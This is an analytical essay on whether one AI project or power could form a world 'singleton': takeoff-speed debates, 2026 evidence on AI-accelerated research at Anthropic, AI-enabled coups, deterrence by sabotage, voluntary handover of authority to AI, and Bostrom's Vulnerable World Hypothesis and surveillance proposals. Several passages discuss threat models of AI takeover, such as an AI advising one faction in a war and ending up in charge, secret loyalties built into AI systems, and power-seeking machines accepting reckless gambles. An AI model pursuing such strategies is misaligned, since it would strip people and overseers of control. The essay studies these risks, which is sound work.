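A six-month lead is plausible. Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that the second project usually followed the first within a few months to a few years. The doubling time is less certain. One available measure for current AI is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, published by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that this length doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a six-month lead gives a ratio of about 3.3 in task length. But a model that can handle tasks three times as long is not three times as powerful in general, and the measurement gives no evidence of a doubling every two weeks.

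*The polarity problem* gives a general condition for a single winner among AI systems that seek power and would use it to stop other systems from gaining as much. A single winner is likely if the first such system becomes powerful quickly compared with the time before the second one appears.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 whether one project could pull away like this. Yudkowsky, whose posts in the debate included *Singletons Rule OK*, expected a "local" takeoff, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists piled up uranium for weeks with little effect, until each splitting atom set off slightly more than one other on average and the reaction grew by itself.

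The comparison is easy to state in numbers. Suppose every improvement of one unit helps an AI to find a further improvement of *k* units. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

The original improvement only doubles if *k* is 0.5, but grows tenfold if *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1 and stays there, the gains continue until something else stops them.

Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. In a 2008 article he estimated that, if the next economic transition resembled the rise of farming and of industry, the world economy might double every week to every month, about as fast as the last row of the table. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because most innovation consists of many small improvements that people sell to or copy from one another. An AI project buys its chips and tools from other firms and learns from their results.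 In the formula, *k* might exceed 1 for the whole world while staying well below 1 inside any single project.

They also disagreed about how much one clever design could achieve. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet only humans build cities. Hanson said that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right had mattered more. Yudkowsky's example can also support Hanson, since a person who had never learned from others would not build a city either.

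The history of AI since 2008 partly supports each of them. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it made a larger difference than Hanson's experience would have suggested. But every major developer soon adopted it, as Hanson would have expected. The best systems have come from companies with enormous computing budgets, which looks little like a small team discovering the secret of intelligence on its own.

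Christiano, writing as a guest in Grace's reading group, argued for diffusion on the grounds that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even that would have brought its output to about an eighth of the world's in 2014, and a 1,000-fold increase would have left it smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The leading companies' budgets have since grown, and a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same output.

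AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a common version of this view, in which growth is continuous, many projects share it through trade and theft, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. The article disputes the conclusion that these conditions prevent any project from gaining a decisive advantage. The table above suggests one way gradual growth could still produce a winner. Suppose rivals can copy anything the leader has done within three months. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is never more than about 20% ahead. If it doubled every two weeks, the leader would be about 90 times ahead, so copying prevents a large gap only if it speeds up along with invention.

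### Why capability is not yet power

A ratio of 8,000 between two AI systems is not enough to predict who would win a conflict between their owners, because some powers do not scale with intelligence. A country with a few hundred nuclear missiles can destroy another country's cities even if its computers are inferior. To stop it, an AI would have to find and disable nearly all the missiles or persuade the people who control them.

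Ownership also matters. Grace noted that the copies of an AI system could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people would be giving them different orders. For example, a company that sells the same model to rival armies does not control either army. She called this the usual outcome of new technologies. She added that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it in the hope of taking over the world, since writing is of little use to one person.

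Members of the reading group cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Other readers objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to European diseases, took rulers hostage, and were joined by many local people who wrongly believed they would do well afterwards. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the fighting ended.

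This is a fair answer to the idea that a machine would have to fight humanity alone. It also shows that the machine's power would depend for some time on people who could change sides. Christiano doubted that an AI would be better suited to conflict than to ordinary business, because war requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. Bostrom also expected governments that foresaw an intelligence explosion to monitor or take over the leading projects. In that case, a state would hold the decisive advantage, even though a company had done the work.

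Whoever gained such an advantage might decline to use it, as the United States arguably did during its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to form a singleton. One reader illustrated this with a gamble that offers a 50% chance of world supremacy and a 50% chance of destruction. A government would probably refuse it. A machine that valued resources in proportion to how much it had would accept much worse odds, because even a 1% chance of having a thousand times as much would be worth ten times what it already had. The argument applies only to machines with such goals. Goertzel objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treated the dangers of a reward-maximizing design as dangers of AI in general, and discussed the worst outcomes as though they had shown them to be likely rather than possible.

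### The leading developers in 2026

There is now some direct evidence for the feedback that Yudkowsky described. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

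The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Other measures of AI's contribution are also hard to interpret. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, warned that this did not mean eight times as much research. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa still concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

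Whether one developer is accelerating more than the others matters more for a singleton than the acceleration itself. If all developers double their pace, everyone's lead in months stays roughly the same but is worth more in capability, so a six-month lead that meant a ratio of 1.4 would mean a ratio of 2. If only one developer doubles its pace, it also gains a year's worth of its rivals' progress every year. METR compared Anthropic mainly with Anthropic's own past, so its central estimate cannot show which of these is happening. Some rapid improvement may also come from catching up, which narrows a gap.

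There is less evidence about the gaps themselves. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, wrote that many people credit Anthropic with a lead at the frontier but did not measure it. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, one would have about three times the other's revenue after one year and eight times after two. No company can keep growing tenfold a year for long, and customers are free to buy elsewhere. Todd also mentioned fierce competition from open-source models, which holds prices below what the technology is worth to its users. Hanson expected this kind of diffusion.

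A different part of the METR investigation suggests that ideas may spread less freely than they did in 2017. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. It evidently believes that it knows useful things its competitors have not yet worked out. Outsiders cannot judge how many months of lead these secrets provide.

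Public comparisons may also understate the real gap. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cited reporting that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had begun asking whether some internal models were safe to release at all. If companies keep their best systems for their own research, customers and rivals will see only the older ones. But the reporting was about two companies, so it is not evidence of a single leader.

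During the METR investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could have slowed its rivals alone. His appeal suggests that the leading developers still face a coordination problem.

### Seizing power inside one country

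A project might use AI to take over its own country long before it could dominate the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this could happen. People who seize power have always needed the help of many others, including soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. A leader would no longer need these people's consent if AI systems could do their work.

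This protection depends heavily on how many people a plot needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it, independently of the others. The probability that it stays secret is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If machines replace all but five of the conspirators, the probability rises to about 77%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three dangers. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly make military or government AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system before others adopted it, so that it appeared to serve them until the coup. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Their remedies include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and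 giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

A successful coup would produce a dictatorship in one country, but not a singleton as long as other states could resist it. The global danger comes from combining a coup with a decisive strategic advantage. If a country already dominated all others, whoever seized its government would gain that dominance without having to win the race. The coup could also happen before the country achieved world domination.

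Secret loyalties would also make it harder to trust treaty bots and other machines that enforce agreements. If one company supplied every government's AI inspectors and had hidden an instruction in them, a treaty meant to prevent a takeover might be the easiest way to carry one out. Inspectors from several rival suppliers would be safer, though somewhat less efficient.

### Rivals who would rather sabotage

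The mechanism described so far assumes that the followers do not try to stop the leader. *The free world must prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead of China. A Chinese official who accepted the same premise would have good reason to stop the United States from developing superintelligence first, by force if necessary.

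Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state that bids aggressively for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and end by bombing data centers. They named this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They thought the leading AI powers were already in it, since a large data center is easy to find and hard to defend.

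Sabotage has one advantage over trying to catch up, which is that a six-month delay cancels a six-month lead however fast capability is doubling. But rivals must act before the leader can protect itself, and they may not know when that time has come. Satellites can photograph a data center but not a better training method. The fact that a missile launch is unmistakable also helped nuclear deterrence, but nobody has agreed what counts as a bid for dominance in AI. A government that mistakes a rival's new data center for one could start a war over a commercial project.

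If the theory is correct, one state's breakthrough is less likely to produce a singleton than Bostrom's mechanism implies. Several powers would watch and restrain one another, with no agency above them. They might find this so dangerous that they would prefer a joint project or common inspections. Deterrence would then have brought them closer to a negotiated singleton, though the theory does not imply that they would take that step.

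### Handing over decisions willingly

In November 2026 a public dispute began over a route to a singleton that requires no seizure of power. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the machines are safer. The article also mentioned an Anthropic product vision slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

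Several leaders of rival companies rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, by then in charge of AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei also rejected it. According to Castro, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

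If anyone built the god on the slide and it really ruled, it would be a singleton, like Bostrom's friendly superintelligent machine. The slide is weak evidence that anyone is trying to build one, since a phrase in an old presentation is not a plan. Most of the decisions in dispute are also much smaller. Hospitals could let some AI systems choose treatments and banks could let others approve loans without reducing the number of independent powers in the world.

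Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable for a single decision but becomes less clear as the tasks add up. A government that lets AI systems draft its budget, plan its defense and assess its enemies may keep the legal right to overrule them but lose the ability to tell when it should. Castro mentioned that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that within a couple of decades people will no longer understand the financial and political systems that control their lives.

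Even such dependence would not create a singleton if each state relied on its own systems and those systems continued the old rivalries. A singleton might form if all the states relied on copies of one system that acted together, or on different systems that could bargain with one another and enforce their agreements. No government would have to surrender to another, and people might not notice when the last independent decision-maker disappeared.

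## From the singleton of 2006 to the global governance of 2019

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom described a kind of world order and then listed what it would be good for. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he started instead with what future inventions might do to civilization and asked what powers would be needed to prevent it. He compared invention to pulling balls from a giant urn, with no way to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thought humanity had avoided one through luck, since it had not been particularly careful or wise.

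### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological progress will sooner or later give people capabilities that will almost certainly devastate civilization, unless it first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
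- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom called these few the "apocalyptic residual".

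The word "anarchic" therefore applies to individuals as well as states. Even well-run countries have murders, although they forbid them. They can survive this because one murderer can do only limited harm.

Bostrom set the threshold for devastation well below extinction. He counted any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15% means 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less.

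Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Somebody who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust that left survivors. But the lower threshold weakens the case for any irreversible measure, because civilization might recover from losing 15% of its people.

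Bostrom called the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and did not argue that it is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Like the singleton hypothesis, it has no deadline, so no number of years without a catastrophe could refute it.

### Easy nuclear weapons

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. Building a bomb turned out to require materials that only a large industrial effort could produce. Bostrom imagined a world in which a bomb required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a certain way.

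Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stay silent without telling them why. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it too. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, with constant police raids and execution on the spot for anyone who kept them. Bostrom called this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build a bomb any longer.

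The weapon need not be able to kill everyone. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each successful attack killed a million people, which is an invented figure, 1,200 attacks would reach the 15% threshold. The attackers would not have to cooperate or even know of one another.

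### A first strike without retaliation

The other danger comes from governments with ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s, each nuclear superpower could suffer a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, partly because nobody could reliably find all its missile submarines. Bostrom imagined a world in which submarines were easy to track, a nuclear explosion disabled other nuclear weapons over a much wider area than it really does, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. In that world, the side that struck first would have come through fairly well, or at least might have expected to.

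A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this changes a government's choice. Suppose that being attacked costs a country 100 units, and that attacking first costs it 10 in fallout and lost trade. If *p* is the probability that the rival is about to attack, then striking first looks better whenever

100*p* > 10

or whenever *p* is above 10%. If the rival could retaliate in full, attacking would itself cost 100 and would never look better than waiting. Without retaliation, a modest suspicion is enough. The rival can do the same calculation, and each government has reason to raise its estimate of *p* because it knows the other is worried too.

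As in the arms-race game, neither side needs to be malicious, but here the parties may have only hours to resolve the situation. Bostrom noted that better sensors, data processing and drones already threatened to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

### Remedies that do too little

Bostrom considered four ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He turned to the last two after arguing that the first two offer only limited protection.

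Applying Joy's remedy of relinquishment to technology in general would mean stopping invention almost everywhere. Bostrom thought this unrealistic, and he counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He did favor giving up some lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make the material for bombs easier to produce. His 2002 policy of differential technological development would only gain time.

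Changing motives does surprisingly little against easy weapons. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how destructive the weapon will be. It may take one willing person to devastate civilization, or a hundred, or many thousands. Suppose that the required number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. A residual of 8,000 people covers about 3.9 of these tenfold steps, and a residual of 4,000 covers about 3.6. The risk falls in the same proportion:

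3.6 / 3.9 ≈ 0.92

Halving the number of would-be destroyers thus removes about 8% of the danger. The prospects are better for the first-strike problem, because only a few governments would have to change. Bostrom remarked that the scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, but he did not explain how to bring that about.

He also considered more specific measures. Censorship cannot prevent other people from making the same discovery. Controls on materials are useless if the materials are glass and batteries, and the threat of punishment does not stop someone willing to die.

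An argument by elimination can go wrong if several weak remedies add up to a strong one. Ten measures that each removed 30% of the danger would together leave less than 3% of it if they worked independently. Bostrom's best reply is that they would not work independently. If a weapon uses household materials and its design is already public, censorship and controls on materials both fail against every attacker. Still, the argument shows only that the partial measures give no general protection, and they might be enough for the dangers that actually arise.

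### The High-tech Panopticon

Preventive policing would require a state to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrated it with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's activities and the objects involved. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and other people monitor the officers.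 Bostrom deliberately gave the device an Orwellian name to remind readers that such a system could have other uses.

Bostrom calculated that monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to almost $1.1 trillion a year, which was under 1% of world GDP after adjusting for price differences between countries and about 1.2% at market exchange rates. The $140 is the price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost to build one now. He suggested that at that price the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

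The number of officers needed depends heavily on how often the AI raises a false alarm. If it referred each of 8 billion people to an officer once a year, and each referral took ten minutes, the work would occupy about 700,000 full-time officers. Daily referrals would require around 256 million, or one person in every 31, and $140 would not cover their wages.

The system must also miss very few real plots, and how few depends on the weapon. With 8,000 attackers who could each kill a million people, the police would have to stop 85% of them to keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold. If each attacker could kill everyone, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 for humanity to have even a 90% chance of survival, and no police force has come close to that record.

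Bostrom described two ways people might come to accept such surveillance. It could spread gradually because each addition is convenient, until one more step completes it. Or the destruction of a few cities could frighten governments into a crash program. He expected strong public support at that point even for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

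Bostrom doubted that governments could safely wait for such a shock. Building the system would take years, but the warning might come only hours or days before the first attacks, for instance if a blogger explained how to misuse a newly published result. So he considered building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledged that this would leave future governments with a ready-made instrument of oppression.

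### Authority over states

Watching citizens does nothing to stop a government that wants to strike first. It might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Bostrom thought better surveillance might help states verify a treaty, but he found it equally plausible that it would increase the danger states pose to each other.

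Bostrom wrote that effective global governance would make the first-strike problem trivial. The authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors with whatever access they need. Alternatively, it could keep its own arsenal in case anyone tries to rearm. The solution is trivial only because Bostrom defines effective governance as the ability to impose one. Creating the authority is the hard part, and he admitted that he would say little about the difficulties.

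Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a plague that killed billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom compared a state that refused to introduce it, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other governments would then have grounds to force it to comply. This goes much further than saying that countries should police themselves, because it would allow outsiders to override a democratic decision.

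The authority could nevertheless be narrow. It would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress races for weapons of mass destruction, and control the development and use of the most dangerous technologies, but not to make states cooperate on other matters.

A singleton need not be a world institution. Bostrom wrote that one superpower could in theory satisfy the hypothesis if it became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in a dire emergency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on the risks of superintelligence, covers a practical question that this raises, which is how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. It gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example and cites Bostrom's paper. It suggests that, if an American national project succeeded, people could leave the question to future superintelligent systems.

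### The two papers compared

The table sets the 2005 text of *What is a Singleton?*, which a journal published in 2006, beside the paper of 2019.

| | *What is a Singleton?* | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Arms races, a race for space, extreme inequality, harmful evolution | Inventions that lead individuals or states to devastate civilization |
| Threshold | None given | 15% of people dead, or world GDP down by over 50% for more than a decade |
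| Required powers | Preventing threats to its own supremacy; controlling major features of its domain, such as taxation | Stopping almost every catastrophic act by individuals; settling the gravest problems between states |
| Who may hold them | A world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an upload, or people who share values or a moral code | States for policing; strong multilateral institutions or a dominant superpower for global governance |
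| Role of AI | A possible singleton, or the source of a decisive lead | Interpreting surveillance recordings; also a possible black ball |
| View of history | Political units keep growing, which points to a singleton | Humanity has been lucky, and surveillance is advancing faster than global governance |
| Strength of recommendation | Forecasts a singleton as more likely than not; gives reasons for and against one | Gives a new reason for stronger powers but no overall verdict |

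In 2019 Bostrom still held that some problems require coordination at the top level, and that the coordinator could be one dominant power. In both texts he accepted that concentrating authority means a single failure could ruin everything. In 2005 he wrote that all the eggs would be in one basket, and in 2019 he called this a "single point of failure".

The largest addition in the 2019 paper is control over individuals. The earlier text mentions surveillance only as a technology that could help a singleton form and stay in power, while the 2019 paper treats it as part of what civilization needs to survive. Bostrom had already wanted to promote surveillance in 2002, so the 2019 paper returns to an idea that the singleton article had left out.

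Bostrom's use of history also changed. In the singleton article he suggested that a catastrophe could speed up support for a world authority. In 2019 he pointed out that the superpowers had lived in fear of nuclear annihilation for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. He saw a fast and robust trend in states' ability to monitor their own citizens, but no comparable trend toward effective global governance. Developing surveillance before global governance is dangerous if surveillance can worsen conflict between states, as he thought possible.

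Bostrom qualified his case for surveillance and global governance. He wrote that the strength of the reason for them is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Futurism's *Big Brother* quotes him telling a TED conference audience that both have "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". A commenter on the EA Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics often misread him, and that he called mass surveillance necessary only for a germ that a single person could use to kill billions. The commenter was right that the claim is conditional, but made the condition too narrow. In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom says that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance.

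### Whether the first paper anticipated the second

In the 2019 paper, the word "singleton" appears only in the reference list, in the title of the 2006 article. Bostrom cited that article once, along with two other works, for the good consequences that stronger surveillance and global governance might have apart from protecting civilization. He did not present these measures as an application of the singleton hypothesis.

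The 2006 singleton article can fairly be said to have anticipated the global half of the remedy, since it had already proposed that one top-level agency could prevent an arms race that states could not stop by themselves. But it did not propose preventive policing or anticipate the argument for it, and a reader who had only that article could not have derived the freedom tag from it. *Existential Risks* comes closer, since it combines dangerous individuals, surveillance and the overriding of national sovereignty.

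Preventive policing alone does not amount to a singleton. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had its own High-tech Panopticon, they could still go to war with one another, and the world would remain multipolar.

The kind of global governance Bostrom described, however, would count as a singleton. An authority that could disarm all nuclear powers against their will, and then keep inspectors in their laboratories, would have no equal. It might leave taxes and borders alone, but any country would find it hard to resist if it decided to change them. Its narrow mandate would not disqualify it, because a singleton may limit its own use of power. *Superintelligence* defines a singleton as an agency able to solve all major global coordination problems, and the authority would meet that definition still more easily.

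Apart from two exceptions, the 2019 remedy is in substance a singleton with a limited task but no limit on the force it could use. First, states could control one weapon through a treaty that none of them wanted to break, without creating any agency above themselves. That would deal with only one black ball, however, and Bostrom wanted a general ability to handle whatever comes out of the urn. Second, a superpower might be strong enough to impose an emergency plan today but unable to stop a rival from catching up in ten years. Bostrom wrote in a note that such an advantage would presumably already be "a form of de facto (weak or latent) global governance", but by the 2005 definition it would be a singleton only if the superpower could also prevent the rival's rise.

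### Hanson's objections

Bostrom circulated the paper a year before the journal published it. In a blog post with almost the same title, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) praised him as one of the best analysts of the future but disagreed with his decision to say almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance. Bostrom had explained that these were already well known. Hanson replied that the advantages are well known too, and that if looking for new advantages in the distant future is worthwhile, so is looking for new disadvantages.

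Bostrom had warned readers not to treat his silence on the opposing arguments as a judgment that they are weak, and he left the overall balance open. This answers a charge of bias but not the whole objection, because he also wrote that his new reason should make people more favorable to strong governance than they would otherwise have been. That is true only if nobody finds an equally weighty new reason against such governance.

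Hanson also asked for evidence. Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, but he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. He later added a 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that one person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also added a finding by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

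A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that someone can steal a bomb without paying what it cost to build. More generally, a black ball would break from past trends. In 1930, a chart of the largest explosion anyone could cause would have given little warning of nuclear weapons. But the lack of a steady trend still matters for how soon to act. If small groups were becoming steadily more dangerous, governments could estimate when they would need the Panopticon. Without such a trend, they would have to build it against a danger that might come next year, in a thousand years or never.

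Hanson's broadest worry was that "bad cases make bad law". Legal experts warn against changing a law in response to an extreme case, and he thought the same might apply to policy based on extreme and unlikely scenarios. Suppose, with invented figures, that a black ball has a 10% chance of appearing and that a world authority would prevent 80% of the resulting disasters. The authority would then reduce the risk of disaster by 8 percentage points. If permanent tyranny would be just as bad as devastation, the authority is worth having only when its chance of becoming one is below 8%. One careful person might put that chance at 2% and another at 30%, and no evidence could settle their disagreement. Bostrom's statement that the case is as strong as the hypothesis is probable sets up the calculation correctly but does not supply the numbers.

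Hanson concluded that the priority should be to improve governance, so that people can enjoy its benefits with fewer drawbacks. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he warned that better governance could be dangerous too. He had long thought a world government likely eventually, and feared that it might decay, destroy civilization or forbid the colonization of space. He had been reassured that existing kinds of government seemed too incompetent to run a world for long. But futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies, might be competent enough. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep residents content, it could prevent rivals from rising while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction. This is the sort of new disadvantage he had asked Bostrom to look for, and it applies to any authority competent enough to provide what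 the 2019 paper requires.

### Nielsen's search for a gentler answer

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science and technology develop, took the hypothesis more seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he wrote that for most of his life he had implicitly believed what he now called the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He meant this as a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, but both would be true if future technology were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity and very unlikely to kill the rest, because Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe is lower than Nielsen's.

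Nielsen thought the dispute depended on whether "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe, are possible. The price of energy is no obstacle. By his estimate, the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000, and one American hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion because of everything else its scientists had to learn and make.

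He also imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen had made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the example is a reply to Hanson's demand for a trend, because the planet's records would show no rise in fire damage before the first fire.

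Nielsen was unwilling to accept the Panopticon in exchange for safety. He wrote that people should be extremely hesitant to live under "Big Brother", and he suspected that there were other solutions. One idea he wanted to explore was making protective technology profitable. Companies now gain from selling risky inventions, while much of the benefit of safety goes to people who do not pay for it. A tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax, might partly correct this imbalance. It could slow the arrival of a recipe for ruin, but it would not deter somebody who wanted to use one. Countries would also be tempted to waive the tax to attract companies, which is another coordination problem.

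Nielsen's other idea was "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while detecting catastrophic plots. He observed that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen, yet Apple seems to have done relatively little harm. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and they rarely share the work with people whose motives differ from theirs. He found this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try.

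Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2019. In his version, several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. But safeguards against abuse can also delay a rescue. If five parties must agree within an hour, and each has a 95% chance of responding in time, all five will respond in time only about 77% of the time. Removing the need for their consent makes the system faster but easier to abuse. Beneficial surveillance would also not solve the first-strike problem, since a government can plan an attack without breaking any of its own laws.

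### The Manchester Compact

Governments are considering arrangements far weaker than a singleton. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

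Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims it would have. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and quickly report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

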